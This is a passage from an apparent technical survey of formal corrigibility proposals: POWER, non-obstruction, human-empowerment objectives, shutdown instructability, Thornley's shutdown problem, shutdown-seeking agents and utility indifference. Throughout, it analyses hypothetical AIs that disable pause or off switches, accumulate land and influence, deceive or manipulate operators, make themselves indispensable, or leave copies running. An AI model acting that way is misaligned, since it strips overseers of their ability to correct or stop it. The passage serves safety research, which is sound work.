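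Give each project an independent uniform reward, and suppose the human always waits. With γ close to 1, POWER is again about k/(k + 1), where k is the number of projects still within reach:

| Plots the AI has passed up | Projects still within reach | POWER | Human can force shutdown within two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.99 | yes |
| 90 | 10 | 0.91 | yes |
| 99 | 1 | 0.50 | yes |

An AI whose project is already fixed needs at most one plot. But if its operators might later assign it any of the hundred projects, it keeps the most options by buying the whole town. AG EF off holds throughout, and so does the stronger condition that the human can always force shutdown within two steps, whatever the AI does. Both conditions still hold if new plots keep appearing and the AI keeps buying them forever, because the human can always press the shutdown button at the next opportunity.

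*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* argues that an AI which seeks power but doesn't resist shutdown would probably do limited damage, since people would turn it off as soon as they noticed. Shutdown is a good defense against sudden misbehavior, but it works less well against gradual accumulation, where each purchase is small and legal and the town may depend on the AI's farms by the time anyone objects. Shutting the AI down would prevent further purchases without returning the land it had already bought.

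Conversely, an AI that cuts its switch and enters C, as originally drawn, makes shutdown unreachable without gaining any POWER over S. A designer who wants to prevent both needs separate requirements. "The AI never owns more than ten plots" is an ordinary path property, which a monitor can check from the record of sales. "The residents can always get the land back" is a branching property, and it fails with the AI's first purchase, since sales are final. The ten-plot limit is easier to enforce, but the AI could still accumulate money, computers or influence.

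## Preserving the human's options instead of the machine's

Some methods measure what people can achieve once the AI is acting, so they would count the residents' loss of their land, which AUP and POWER miss. They count the off switch as one human option among many, so giving up the switch to gain other options can also raise the score.

### Non-obstruction

Turner calls an AI *non-obstructive* for a set S of goals if turning it on leaves the human no worse off for any of them:

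V_P(on) ≥ V_P(off) for every goal P in S

V_P is the human's attainable utility for goal P, meaning the expected payoff if she acts as she would with goal P and the AI follows its own policy. The left side is this value starting from the AI being turned on, and the right side is the value starting from it being left off.

In Turner's example, a human who leaves the AI off can choose donuts or dogs. If she turns it on, the AI chooses pancakes, donuts or dogs. Suppose each goal gives 1 point for one of the three outcomes and nothing for the others. In the last column, the AI can also hand her the choice.

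| Her goal | AI off | AI picks pancakes | AI picks donuts | AI lets her pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancakes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Donuts | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dogs | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An AI that always picks pancakes obstructs two of the goals the human might have, and one that always picks donuts obstructs one. Any fixed pick obstructs some possible goal, because it doesn't depend on what she wants. Because her own choices depend on her goal, an AI that leaves her in control can be non-obstructive for many goals without knowing which one she has.

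The inequality correctly handles the contented human in the switch example because it also covers goals she doesn't have. If she wanted the AI off, she could press the switch in the basic version, but not after the AI had cut it. The inequality also covers much manipulation. Turner imagines asking an AI for help buying shoes and ending up with blue ones regardless of what one originally wanted. Such an AI obstructs most preferences about shoes. Similarly, an AI that could talk any operator out of pressing the switch would obstruct the goal of turning it off, even though AG EF off would still hold.

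Non-obstruction doesn't require that people can correct the AI. Turner describes an AI that nobody can modify, but that makes people better able to achieve their goals and then lets them decide the future. Correctability doesn't guarantee non-obstruction either. An AI might accept every correction and manipulate nobody, yet move so fast that it does damage before anyone can react. Turner therefore sees corrigibility as a means to non-obstruction. It is still important, because people can rarely be sure in advance that an AI will help them, and they need to be able to correct it if it doesn't. *Human Control* proves a formal link between non-obstruction and shutdown on request, which the next section covers.

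The comparison with "off" has problems similar to those of AUP's baselines. If a hostile AI from another laboratory would have killed everyone anyway, an AI that kills everyone first counts as obstructing nothing. And if people would respond to "off" by turning on a nearly identical AI, we learn little about either machine from the comparison. Turner proposes interpreting "off" reasonably, as what the designers could achieve by their own efforts over, say, a month.

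The verdict also depends on how well people pursue their goals. If the calculation assumes they always find the best plan, an AI can pass by leaving them a way out that no real person would discover. Turner replies that non-obstruction is a way to understand why corrigibility is desirable, not a constraint for an AI to optimize under. That is fair, but it means someone other than the AI has to judge whether the inequality holds.

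The inequality is also demanding, because a large gain for one goal can't make up for a loss on another. An AI may violate it by telling people something they need to know, if the news makes them slightly worse at pursuing some goal they don't have. Averaging over goals would permit the AI to tell them, but it would also permit an AI that helps with most goals and makes a few impossible.

### How much people can change the AI's policy

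Turner has also tried to measure correctability itself. His *policy-modification corrigibility* adapts *empowerment*, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005 to measure how much an agent's actions control its future states. Both use mutual information, which measures in bits how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Turner's version is

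max I(human's policy now; AI's policy at a later time n),

where the maximum is over all probability distributions on the policies the human is capable of following.

Suppose the AI has policy A, and the human can either leave it alone or try to install policy B.

| Result of her attempt | Bits |
|---|---|
| It always installs B | 1 |
| It installs B half the time, and otherwise A remains | 0.32 |
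| It never works, because the AI has disabled the terminal | 0 |
| The AI does the reverse, keeping A if she asks for B and adopting B if she doesn't | 1 |

In the first row, the maximum comes from making each of her policies equally likely. The AI's later policy is then equally likely to be either one, and learning what she did removes all the uncertainty, so she controls one bit. In the second row, the maximum comes from her trying to install B with probability 0.4. The AI ends up with B 20 percent of the time, which is 0.72 bits of uncertainty. Learning what she did reduces this to 0.4 bits, because in the 40 percent of cases where she tries to install B, she succeeds only half the time. She therefore controls 0.32 bits.

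Because the measure takes a maximum, the terminal counts in full even if the contented human never uses it, and the calculation needs no forecast of her behavior. But the last row shows that the measure counts the human's influence even when the AI does not obey her, as Turner points out. He adds that an AI would also score well if it killed the human just before adopting the policy she had asked for.

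*tailcalled comments on Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* describes what might happen if an AI tried to maximize this number. It could lock the human in a box with a computer that gives her complete control over the AI once she enters a password. She is physically able to type the password, so she may count as having enormous influence, which is the same problem as in the bank robber example.

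An AI could also score well by letting people change only what doesn't matter. If they can choose between two reactions to each of ten situations that will never arise, they can install 2¹⁰ different policies and the AI scores 10 bits, compared with 1 bit for a reliable off switch. Or it could offer to obey anyone who first enters its torture chamber. tailcalled expects an optimizer to prefer such offers, because people won't accept them and so won't interfere with its later actions. Turner replied that he wasn't proposing a solution, and that the measure captures only a "shard" of corrigibility.

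### Trading the AI's task against people's futures

An AI that releases a swarm of nanobots and then lets people switch it off satisfies a requirement to allow shutdown, but people have still lost control of the future. Zoellner uses this example in *Corrigibility, Much more detail than anyone wants to Read* to argue that corrigibility is a trade-off rather than a yes-or-no property. The proposed measure compares the futures a person can reach with the AI present to those she could reach without it. The resulting coefficient is highest if the AI takes nothing away and lowest if it leaves her only one future. The AI then maximizes a mixture of its task and this coefficient, with a weight λ that ranges from 0 (only the task counts) to 1 (only her options count).

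In the toy example, the AI and a person share a battery, and each move uses one unit of charge. The AI moves first and then shuts down. The more charge it leaves, the more places the person can reach. When λ is low, the AI uses up the battery on its task. At intermediate values it makes one useful move and stops, and when λ is high it uses no charge.

To see how sensitive this is, suppose the score is (1 − λ) × task points + λ × places left:

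| AI's plan | Task points | Places left | Best if λ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the whole battery | 4 | 1 | below 0.50 |
| Make one useful move | 2 | 3 | 0.50 to 0.67 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 4 | above 0.67 |

If the designer multiplies all task points by ten, the middle range moves to between 0.91 and 0.95. Zoellner expects a wide range of weights to give much the same behavior, but also notes that rescaling the task amounts to changing λ. A weight that works for one task may therefore not work for another.

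A reader of the post worried that an AI with λ = 1 would stop people from reducing their own options rather than do nothing. For example, a person may want to glue a vase to a shelf so that it can't fall. She could then no longer move it around the house or smash it, so the AI would have a reason to take away the glue. Zoellner answered that the coefficient refers to the futures a person can reach at the start. Those include futures with a glued vase, so an AI that takes the glue away reduces her options. This answer works if the AI calculates the coefficient once. If it recalculates after every step, as a learning agent naturally would, each new calculation gives it a reason to prevent her next commitment.

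Zoellner also notes that the proposal doesn't help people choose well among their futures or specify whose futures count, and that nobody could calculate the coefficient exactly for the real world. Zoellner suspects that in some toy models the AI ignores its shutdown button whatever the value of λ.

### Measuring human power

The most detailed proposal gives the AI no task besides human power. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, count roughly how many goals a person can achieve, as follows:

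1. A goal is a set of states that she might want to reach. The list of possible goals has to be broad enough that whatever happens fulfills at least one of them.
2. For each goal, a model predicts how she would act if she had it. The model includes her mistakes, her habits and what she expects other people to do.
3. Her capability C for the goal is the probability that she reaches it by acting this way, given how the AI and everyone else behave. Goals that take longer count for less.
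4. Her power in bits is log₂ Σ C^ζ, summed over all the goals.

If she can choose among k goals and be sure of success, each goal's C is 1 and her power is log₂ k. The exponent ζ, which Heitzig and Potham would set to 2, gives more weight to reliable outcomes. Choosing between two certain outcomes gives log₂ 2, or 1 bit. Choosing between two coin tosses, with four different possible outcomes in total, gives log₂ (4 × ¼), or 0 bits.

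People's goals change, and their behavior doesn't fully reveal them. The AI avoids this difficulty by never guessing which goal the human has. The measure replaces the optimal policy in Turner's POWER with a model of how she would pursue each goal, so a code the robber doesn't know adds little to his score.

Further formulas combine people's power at each moment and then add it up over time, scoring steady power higher than fluctuating power. The AI chooses actions with better totals more often, but doesn't always take the best one. This "soft" maximization is a precaution in case the measure leaves out something important.

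The second paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), derives most of these formulas from axioms. One axiom is that moving some capability from a goal she is unlikely to reach to one she is more likely to reach should increase her power. This axiom and a few milder ones imply that ζ must be greater than 1. The discounting in step 3 remains a pragmatic choice.

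In a small world without loops, a computer can calculate everything by working backwards from the final states. For larger worlds, Heitzig and Potham's method first learns how people would pursue each goal and then learns how the AI should act. They tested this on a small grid where a locked door separated a simulated human from part of the map. In all five runs, the AI fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, although it didn't know where the human wanted to go. This shows that the method can produce helpful behavior, but the test used only one map and one human, and it didn't include an off switch.

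### What such an AI would do

If the AI can offer any number of options, its model of human error implies that it should limit how many it offers. The human can achieve little with only a few options, but she often picks the wrong one when there are many. The best number is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably she chooses. For β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is 19 options, from which she picks the one she wants about 53 percent of the time.

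The AI also sometimes asks for confirmation before obeying. If the human gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time and has a discount factor of 0.99 per step, obeying at once gives her a capability of 0.89 for each of two goals. Asking once raises this to 0.964, and asking twice gives 0.958, so the AI asks once. It would also label its buttons and commit to doing what the labels describe, because people can use a machine better if they know how it will react.

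Other predictions fit corrigibility badly. The AI may deceive people about one another. In one example, two people each choose whether to cooperate, with these chances of getting what they want:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| She defects | 1 | 1/6 |

A person who expects the other to defect does better by cooperating. So the AI leads each to expect this, both cooperate, and each has a chance of 3/4. Their measured power goes up because the AI misled them. Soares and colleagues' second condition forbids this deception if the people are the AI's programmers. The measure doesn't rule it out by itself, though Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for false beliefs.

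The AI may also gain more power than the people it serves. Suppose it opens boxes of switches, and people can read fewer than half the labels in each box. It gives them the switches whose labels they can read and keeps the rest, because handing over switches they can't use would only delay opening the next box.

Zhao objects that people don't always want as much power as possible, and decided against a research project on human empowerment partly for this reason. For example, tourists go deep into the ocean in a submarine, and environmentalists volunteer to be tied to a tree. Heitzig and Potham's AI eventually obeys irreversible commands in the confirmation example, since otherwise the human could never reach the goals behind them. But it strongly avoids letting people give up their power permanently. In another example, it provides a pill that causes a permanent coma only if the chance that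 the human takes it is below about one in a million. Many people would welcome this, but the formula applies equally to any irrevocable choice that gives up as much power, however carefully someone has made it.

### When the AI disables its pause button

Heitzig and Potham also consider an AI with a pause button and a destroy button, either of which it can disable. They expect it to disable the destroy button in most cases, because a destroyed AI can never help anyone again. It usually leaves the pause button working.

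Let y be the number of goals the human can reach with the AI's help, and x the number she can reach without it. A working pause button adds one goal, since she can now also have the AI paused. But while it is paused she loses its help, which costs her y − x goals. If x and y are both large and the AI gives the future nearly full weight, it leaves the button working if approximately

p × (y − x) < 1,

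where p is the probability that she has it paused at any given step. With y = 100 and x = 90, the exact limit on p is about 9 percent.

The 2025 paper gave a more reassuring example, with y = 100 and a 1 percent chance each of pausing and destroying. It concluded that the AI would disable both buttons only if the human could reach about one goal without it. The successor's equations give a threshold of about 49 goals for the same numbers. The AI would therefore disable its pause button if it more than doubled what she could achieve and expected her to pause it in one step out of a hundred.

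This is nearly the opposite of corrigibility. The AI leaves the button working if it expects her to press it very rarely, and the more useful the AI thinks it is, the less use of the button it tolerates. People need the button most when the AI is wrong about how much it helps them, but an AI that overestimates its help sets y too high and is more likely to disable the button. Heitzig and Potham say refusing to be paused isn't clearly undesirable, because the AI refuses only when doing so increases total human power, but that follows only if the AI's model is right.

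The limit also depends on how finely the designer divides the goals. If the designer splits each of the other goals into two versions, x and y become 180 and 200, while the pause button still adds only one goal. The limit on p falls from about 9 percent to under 5 percent, although nothing in the world has changed. Thorstad used Dreamland to raise the same objection to counting states. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals come in many more variations than others, and they offer a version that treats every state as a goal. That version removes the separate list of goals, but the count then depends on how the modeler divides the world into states.

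### Users, bystanders and everyone else

The formalizations so far mostly consider a single human. An AI that increases one person's power can reduce another's, for instance if a manager's scheduling assistant keeps reserving the few good meeting rooms. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025; later revised as *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*) studies this on grids with a user, a bystander and an assistant that moves boxes. The assistant learned to maximize the user's empowerment. A bystander counts as disempowered if her total empowerment over the episode is lower than it would be with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random.

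This happened in 27 to 96 percent of the randomly generated grids, depending on the conditions. On the same grids, the rate varied a lot with the assistant's objective, and a more capable assistant didn't always do more harm. The grids are deliberately cramped, so we can't infer from these rates how often a real assistant would disempower anyone. But the results do show that an assistant can harm bystanders without hostile intent, and that this can happen in many different layouts.

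Yang and colleagues argue that reachability can miss such losses, because a bystander may still end up in the same places while other people's actions determine when. Their own measure misses other losses because it uses the mutual information between what people actually do and what happens next, without maximizing over the ways they could act. A contented human who always waits has zero empowerment over the switch whether it works or not, so disconnecting it doesn't lower her measured empowerment.

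An AI could count everyone's power, but then it needs a way to weigh people against each other. Heitzig and Potham combine individual power I, in bits, as

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where the sum runs over all people, and a higher ξ gives more protection to those with the least power. Suppose two people have 1 bit each and ξ = 1. The sum is ½ + ½ = 1. If the AI takes away the first person's last bit, her term alone becomes 1, so no gain for the second person can make up for it.

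With three people this protection fails. The sum starts at 1.5, and if the AI takes one person's last bit and makes the other two enormously powerful, it falls to just over 1, which counts as an improvement. In general, the AI won't trade away a person's last bit for gains to k others who also have 1 bit each if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Ruling out that trade for gains to everyone else on Earth would take a ξ of about 33, and the AI would then give almost no weight to anything except the people with the least power. Heitzig and Potham defend strong protection by appealing to minimal individual rights, but they leave ξ open, and we can't decide mathematically who counts as a person or how much inequality to accept.

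### Measuring power without maximizing it

These measures are graded and can detect losses of reliable choices and some kinds of manipulation that AG EF off misses, so they are useful to an auditor comparing two systems. Using them as an AI's objective is riskier because the AI then benefits from every error in the measure. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* similarly suggests formal measures such as POWER for tracking disempowerment but cautions that they aren't necessarily a suitable target for an AI.

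Heitzig and Potham mention a compromise in which the AI works on some other task but may take only actions that aren't expected to reduce long-term human power below its present level. This removes the incentive to keep increasing people's power against their wishes, but it doesn't settle what to do about the pause button. If the button works now, the rule forbids both disabling it and leaving it alone. Disabling it takes one goal out of the human's reach, and leaving it alone means she may use it and lose the AI's help for a while, so either way her expected long-term power is below its present level. If the button starts out disabled and the AI is very helpful, the rule permits leaving it disabled and forbids repairing it.

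A designer can avoid this by making the human's ability to force shutdown within a deadline a separate requirement that no gain in her other options can outweigh. The measure of power would apply only to actions that meet this requirement. The human would then sometimes pause an AI that was helping her, and would have less power by this measure while it was off.

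## What corrigibility requires beyond a reachable shutdown

A human who can always force an AI to shut down may still fail to do so when she should. Shutting it down may also cause a disaster, or stop only one copy while others keep running. In *Human Control*, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt define *shutdown instructability*, a variant of corrigibility meant to address all three problems.

### A causal model of one request

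Carey and Everitt use a causal model, which is a set of variables with a function for each that determines its value from some of the others and random noise. The AI's decisions have no such function, because its policy determines them. The model can contain any number of variables, but it must include this chain of influence:

D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U

- D₁ is what the AI does before the human decides, such as what it tells her.
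- H is her request. H = 0 means that she asks for shutdown.
- D₂ is the AI's response.
- S is the result. S = 0 means that the AI and any agents it has created are off.
- U is the human's utility, with 0 as a neutral level.

The model covers one request, but a longer interaction is a series of such models, in which D₁ stands for everything the AI has done so far. Separating D₂ from S lets the model represent an AI that tries to obey but can't because it has created helpers it doesn't control.

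A policy is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

1. **Obedience:** P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If the human asks for shutdown, the AI and its helpers are certain to go off.
2. **Vigilance:** With probability 1, the human asks for shutdown whenever her expected utility, given what she can observe, is lower than it would be with shutdown.
3. **Caution:** E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0, where U_{S=0} is her utility if the AI shuts down. Stopping the AI does no harm on average.

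The expression do(H = 0) means setting the request to "shut down" while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Obedience therefore covers requests that the human never makes. If the AI has disabled its off switch, setting H = 0 doesn't turn it off, so it fails the condition even if the human is content and never asks it to shut down. Carey and Everitt also define a weaker version, which this AI would pass because it only has to obey the requests that people actually make.

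Vigilance depends on the AI's real policy, not on what the human believes about it. The human may ask for shutdown more often than necessary, and someone who always asks is vigilant even if she knows nothing. Vigilance is a property of the AI and the human together, so the same AI could meet the condition with a careful operator but not with a careless one.

### What the conditions guarantee

Together, the three conditions guarantee that the human's expected utility is at least 0:

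1. Suppose that in some situation she does worse in expectation than she would with shutdown.
2. A vigilant human asks for shutdown in that situation, and an obedient AI shuts down.
3. She then does exactly as well as with shutdown, which contradicts step 1.
4. So she never does worse in expectation than with shutdown, and by caution, shutdown is worth at least 0 on average.

The guarantee doesn't make the AI useful. An AI that shuts down immediately, whatever anyone asks, meets all three conditions as long as stopping is harmless.

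Carey and Everitt also prove a theorem about non-obstruction, the requirement that an AI leave people no worse off, whichever of a range of goals they have. They consider only joint changes to the human's utility function and behavior that keep her vigilant wherever she was vigilant before. A policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if, under every such change, she does at least as well as she would with shutdown.

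One direction follows from steps 1 to 3, since new values don't affect what the AI does when someone asks it to shut down. For the other direction, suppose the AI would ignore a request in some situation. We can imagine a human who makes that request and is harmed so much by being ignored that she would be better off with the AI turned off. A similar construction works for any lapse in vigilance. The argument holds even if the chance of failure is tiny, so the conditions require probability 1, which no real system is likely to reach.

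The theorem doesn't need a caution condition because *Human Control* compares the AI's policy with shutting the AI down after it has acted. Turner's original version compared turning the AI on with never turning it on. An AI that makes people unable to live without it passes the comparison in *Human Control* but can fail Turner's.

An AI can also shut down at the right times without being obedient. In one example, a chatbot manipulates its users into asking for the opposite of what they want, and then does the opposite of what they ask. It therefore stops talking to exactly those users who dislike talking to it. Carey and Everitt call such a policy *shutdown aligned*. But a user who wanted only for the chatbot to obey her would have an expected utility of −1, compared with 0 if it shut down.

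### Persuading the human never to press

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) lists ways a capable agent could keep people from pressing a shutdown button. The agent could hide behavior they wouldn't like, mislead them with arguments, make promises or threats, or build a decoy button. A decoy takes away the human's ability to shut the AI down knowingly, so it can be detected by the stricter formulas of strategic ability, which require a strategy she knows will work. These formulas can't detect a misleading argument, because she still knows which button works and is free to press it, even though she doesn't know that she should.

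Suppose the AI in the basic version of the switch example proposes plans, half of them good and half bad. A good plan is worth 10 to the human, and shutdown is worth 0. If the AI reports honestly, she stops the bad plans and gets 5 on average. Now suppose it describes every plan as good and she always believes it:

| Cost of a bad plan | Average with honest reports | Average when she believes the lies | Vigilant despite the lies |
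|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | −5 | no |
| 8 | 5 | 1 | yes |

AG EF off and AG ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F off hold in every case because the human can always press the off button. Vigilance fails in the first row, as it should. In the second row, the AI tells the same lies but still satisfies vigilance, because letting it run is better in expectation than stopping, given the little she knows. Carey and Everitt write that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance can't use deception or withhold information to avoid shutdown, but this is true only when the deception makes continuing worse than stopping.

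Carey and Everitt acknowledge that their definition permits other kinds of manipulation. An AI could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, since the cure would outweigh the harm. It could also manipulate someone into being vigilant. Soares and colleagues' second condition forbids any attempt to manipulate or deceive the programmers, whether or not the programmers end up better off. Carey and Everitt chose a condition on behavior partly because an outsider can test it without looking inside the AI, whereas a condition on attempts would need a formal definition of intent.

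### Making shutdown harmful

An AI that runs an electricity network may have a working off switch that nobody can safely use. Suppose leaving the AI on is worth −50 to the human, and turning it off is worth −100 because it causes a blackout. A vigilant human leaves it on, and the AI would obey if she pressed the switch. The AI therefore satisfies the first two conditions and both formulas, but the human can choose only between two bad outcomes. The AI fails caution because turning it off is worth −100, which is below 0.

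Soares and colleagues' four conditions do not require that an AI avoid making itself indispensable, although becoming indispensable is a very effective way to avoid shutdown. Temporal logic can express part of this requirement with a stricter label. The formula AG ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F (off and power on) requires that the human always be able to reach a state in which the AI is off and the power network still works.

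That label covers only the harms the modeler thought of, while caution covers all of them but requires knowing the human's utility. Caution also depends only on the average outcome, so an AI passes if shutdown is worth 1 with 99% probability and −50 with 1% probability, because the expected value is 0.49. Carey and Everitt suggest that the penalties on side effects described earlier could promote caution without a full account of what people value. That seems plausible for an AI that might sabotage the network, but less so for one that people come to depend on over many years because it works well.

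### Leaving copies and successors

If the AI in the switch example also has a move "copy" at W, it can start a second AI on another server. After that move, the system continues as before through states W\*, H\* and S\*, but in S\* only the original is off and the copy runs forever. If the modeler labels S\* "off", AG ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F off holds everywhere, but if "off" means that every copy is off, even AG EF off fails, because no path from W\* leads to S.

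The mistake here is in the label rather than the formula. Carey and Everitt avoid it by including in S every agent the AI has created, so an AI is disobedient if a copy of it ignores requests, even when the original stops at once.

Shutdown has to be checked for all copies together. Suppose two AIs each restart the other immediately after it is turned off, and the human can press only one off button at a time. She can turn off either one whenever she likes, so ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F off₁ and ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F off₂ are both true, but ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F (off₁ and off₂) is false.

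The label also depends on what counts as a successor. A copy of the model clearly counts, but a scheduled program that keeps buying land after the AI has shut down is harder to classify. Carey and Everitt think shutdown should ideally end the AI's influence on the world and responsibly return control to the user. This standard would cover the program, but a modeler must decide which effects count as continued influence before turning the standard into a label.

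### The rule against causing shutdown

The AIs so far get in the way of shutdown, but an AI can also interfere by bringing it about. Thornley therefore states the shutdown problem as designing agents that:

1. shut down when someone presses a shutdown button,
2. don't try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and
3. otherwise pursue goals competently.

The third requirement rules out the AI that always shuts down immediately. The list is narrower than Soares and colleagues' definition, since it doesn't require the agent to repair the button, accept changes to its design or build only corrigible successors.

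The second requirement is hard to meet because, as in the switch example, an agent that prefers to keep running has a reason to prevent the button from being pressed, and one that prefers to be off has a reason to cause it to be pressed. Thornley's first theorem proves this without assuming that the agent maximizes expected utility. The main conditions are that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, prefers a better chance of getting what it wants, and has no preference about interfering with the button for its own sake.

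An agent with no preference about whether the button is pressed would have no reason to influence it, but the second theorem shows that such indifference is difficult to achieve. Suppose an agent discovers facts and, between two courses of events of equal length, prefers the one with more facts. Pairing each of six short courses, with 0 to 5 facts, with each of six long ones, also with 0 to 5 facts, gives 36 pairs. If the agent's preferences are complete and consistent, it can be indifferent in at most 6 of them. For instance, if it is indifferent between a short course with three facts and a long one with two, it must prefer a long one with three to the short one. In the other 30 or more pairs, it prefers one course to the other and so has a reason to influence the button.

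According to the third theorem, a patient agent will even give up something it values now to prevent a later shutdown. For example, an agent might prefer discovering 101 facts tomorrow to discovering 50 today, and consider being shut down tomorrow no better than discovering nothing that day. Such an agent will give up today's 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering the 101 tomorrow.

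### Agents that seek shutdown

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose breaking the rule against causing shutdown on purpose. They would make shutdown an AI's only final goal, but make it hard to reach unless the AI does useful work first. For example, developers could lock the shutdown button in a safe that only a skilled hacker can open, and offer the AI access in return for completing tasks. If the AI learns to hack, it opens the safe and turns itself off, so the goal works as a tripwire for dangerous abilities.

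Such an AI has no reason to take away the human's own switch, so both formulas can hold. It may also satisfy "off eventually", which the contented human's AI fails. But people also want to be able to keep an AI running. In the basic version of the switch example, the human can do this by waiting every time, so ⟨⟨human⟩⟩G (not off) is true at W and H. If the AI gets a move "quit" from W to S, this formula becomes false. Adding the formula to the specification would rule out an AI that turns itself off, but not one that frightens the human into pressing the switch, since she could still have waited.

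Goldstein and Robinson address this worry, which Soares and colleagues had raised. If an AI whose job is to draw cute animals produces disturbing pictures so that people will turn it off, they can shut it down and give the next version better incentives. One option is a "slow shutdown" that first leaves the AI with too little computing power to misbehave. This approach handles disturbing pictures well, but people may not get a second try if the AI's first attempt to force a shutdown is a serious attack.

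The proposal also conflicts with other parts of corrigibility. Goldstein and Robinson concede that the AI may resist having its shutdown goal removed, since removal would make it less likely to shut down. They expect it to build safe helpers, because an AI that designs other AIs faces the same dangers as people who design them. But an AI whose only goal is to shut down has little reason to ensure that its helpers stay safe afterwards.

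*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes giving an AI shutdown as its primary goal and useful work as its secondary goal. The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes (isolated computing environments). The inner sandbox is weak enough that an AI with any worrying ability could escape it and reach an off button just outside. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible.

Conitzer's list of what could go wrong shows that requiring an AI to shut down leaves open how and when it does so. The AI might shut down by blowing up the world. It might first release other powerful AIs to make sure that it stays off, or spend a long time preparing the world for its shutdown. Or people might come to depend on it for their survival before it works out how to shut itself down. Blowing up the world and shutting down after people depend on it are failures of caution, and releasing other AIs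 is another case of the successor problem.

The scheme does have one real advantage over shutdown on request. Conitzer points out that shutdown on request works only if people can judge when an AI has become dangerous and are willing to give up its benefits. An AI that turns itself off doesn't need a vigilant human. Conitzer sketches a proof that people following this scheme would never build a dangerous AI, under four assumptions:

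1. Every dangerous level of ability is above some lower level that is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
2. People test an AI between these two levels before they build a stronger one.
3. That AI immediately escapes and presses the button.
4. People then stop building stronger AI.

Conitzer calls these assumptions rather strong. The fourth reintroduces human judgment, because developers may be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again.

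### Dropping the rule and limiting the demand

Thorstad revises Thornley's statement by replacing the button with a shutdown request, dropping the ban on causing requests, and requiring the agent to comply only in certain circumstances C. For arguments about existential risk, C means circumstances in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Thorstad drops the ban because it may be good for an agent to encourage shutdown when its actions would be catastrophic.

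There is a good case for dropping the ban on causing the shutdown button to be pressed. Soares and colleagues want an AI to report a broken safety measure, and such a report may well lead the programmers to shut it down. Read strictly, Thornley's second requirement forbids an AI from giving this warning in order to get itself shut down. But without the ban, Thorstad's version would also allow an AI to threaten people until they ask for shutdown. A rule against manipulation would work better, because it would allow an honest warning and forbid a threat.

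Limiting the demand to C suits Thorstad's purpose, which is to assess whether the difficulty of shutdown supports arguments for existential risk, but it leaves a gap as a specification. An AI could disable its off switch when nothing it is doing would cause a catastrophe, then enter C a year later. If the ban on preventing requests applies only while the AI is in C, disabling the switch breaks no rule at the time. The formula AG (C → ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F off) closes this gap by requiring that the human be able to force shutdown in every reachable state where C holds, however early the AI disabled the switch. The designer still has to identify those states in advance, and people may most need the switch in a situation nobody recognized as dangerous.

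Thorstad also questions what Thornley's first theorem implies about an agent that has been asked to shut down. An AI might prefer to keep running only until someone asks it to stop, much as Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. The request is evidence that continuing could be catastrophic, and an AI that respects human preferences may also value compliance in itself. This is a fair objection to predicting that such agents will defy a request. It is less reassuring about what they do before the request, because an AI that expects to obey may still prefer that nobody ask.

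### The conditions compared

In the table, "implied" means the property guarantees the condition, "compatible" means it guarantees only part of the condition or something the condition needs, and "missed" means it guarantees none of these. The path properties assume that the record contains the relevant events, such as lies and broken switches.

| Condition | AG EF off | AG ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F off | Matching path property |
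|---|---|---|---|
| The AI obeys each shutdown request | Compatible | Compatible: it may ignore some presses | "Off whenever pressed": implied for requests people make |
| People remain able to shut it down | Compatible: the path may need the AI's help | Implied | "Off whenever pressed": missed if nobody can press |
| It doesn't manipulate or deceive | Missed | Missed | "The AI never lies": compatible, but allows threats and misleading truths |
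| The human asks when she should | Missed | Missed | "She presses whenever an alarm sounds": compatible, but depends on the alarm |
| Shutdown is safe | Missed | Missed | "The power stays on after shutdown": compatible, but covers one harm and only shutdowns that happen |
| Copies and successors go off too | Missed, or compatible if "off" covers them | Missed, or compatible if "off" covers them | "The AI never creates another agent": implied, but stricter than necessary |
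| It repairs or reports a broken switch | Compatible: a repair may be possible | Compatible: people may have another way to stop it | "Every break leads to a repair or report": implied for breaks that happen |
| It lets people change its goals | Missed | Missed | "Every change people order takes effect": implied for changes they order |
| It doesn't cause shutdown requests | Missed | Missed | "The AI never presses its own button": compatible, but allows threats |

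## Objectives designed to keep an agent correctable

A designer can check a finished system against a formula such as AG ⟨⟨human⟩⟩F off, but still has to choose the AI's objective. If that objective gives the AI a reason to disable its off switch, the AI will look for ways to do so that the designer's model left out. Several researchers have therefore tried to write objectives that give the AI no such reason.

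### Utility indifference and the off-switch game

Stuart Armstrong's *utility indifference*, from 2010, adds a correcting term to the agent's utility function so that the expected utility of shutdown always equals that of continuing to run. Suppose the AI in the switch example expects 10 points from running forever. If the human presses the switch, the AI gets 10 points at once, so it has no reason to prevent or provoke the press.

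According to *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024), such an agent also acts as if shutdown were impossible and has no incentive to preserve its ability to shut down safely. It will cut the shutdown switch's wires if that is the shortest route to finishing its job.

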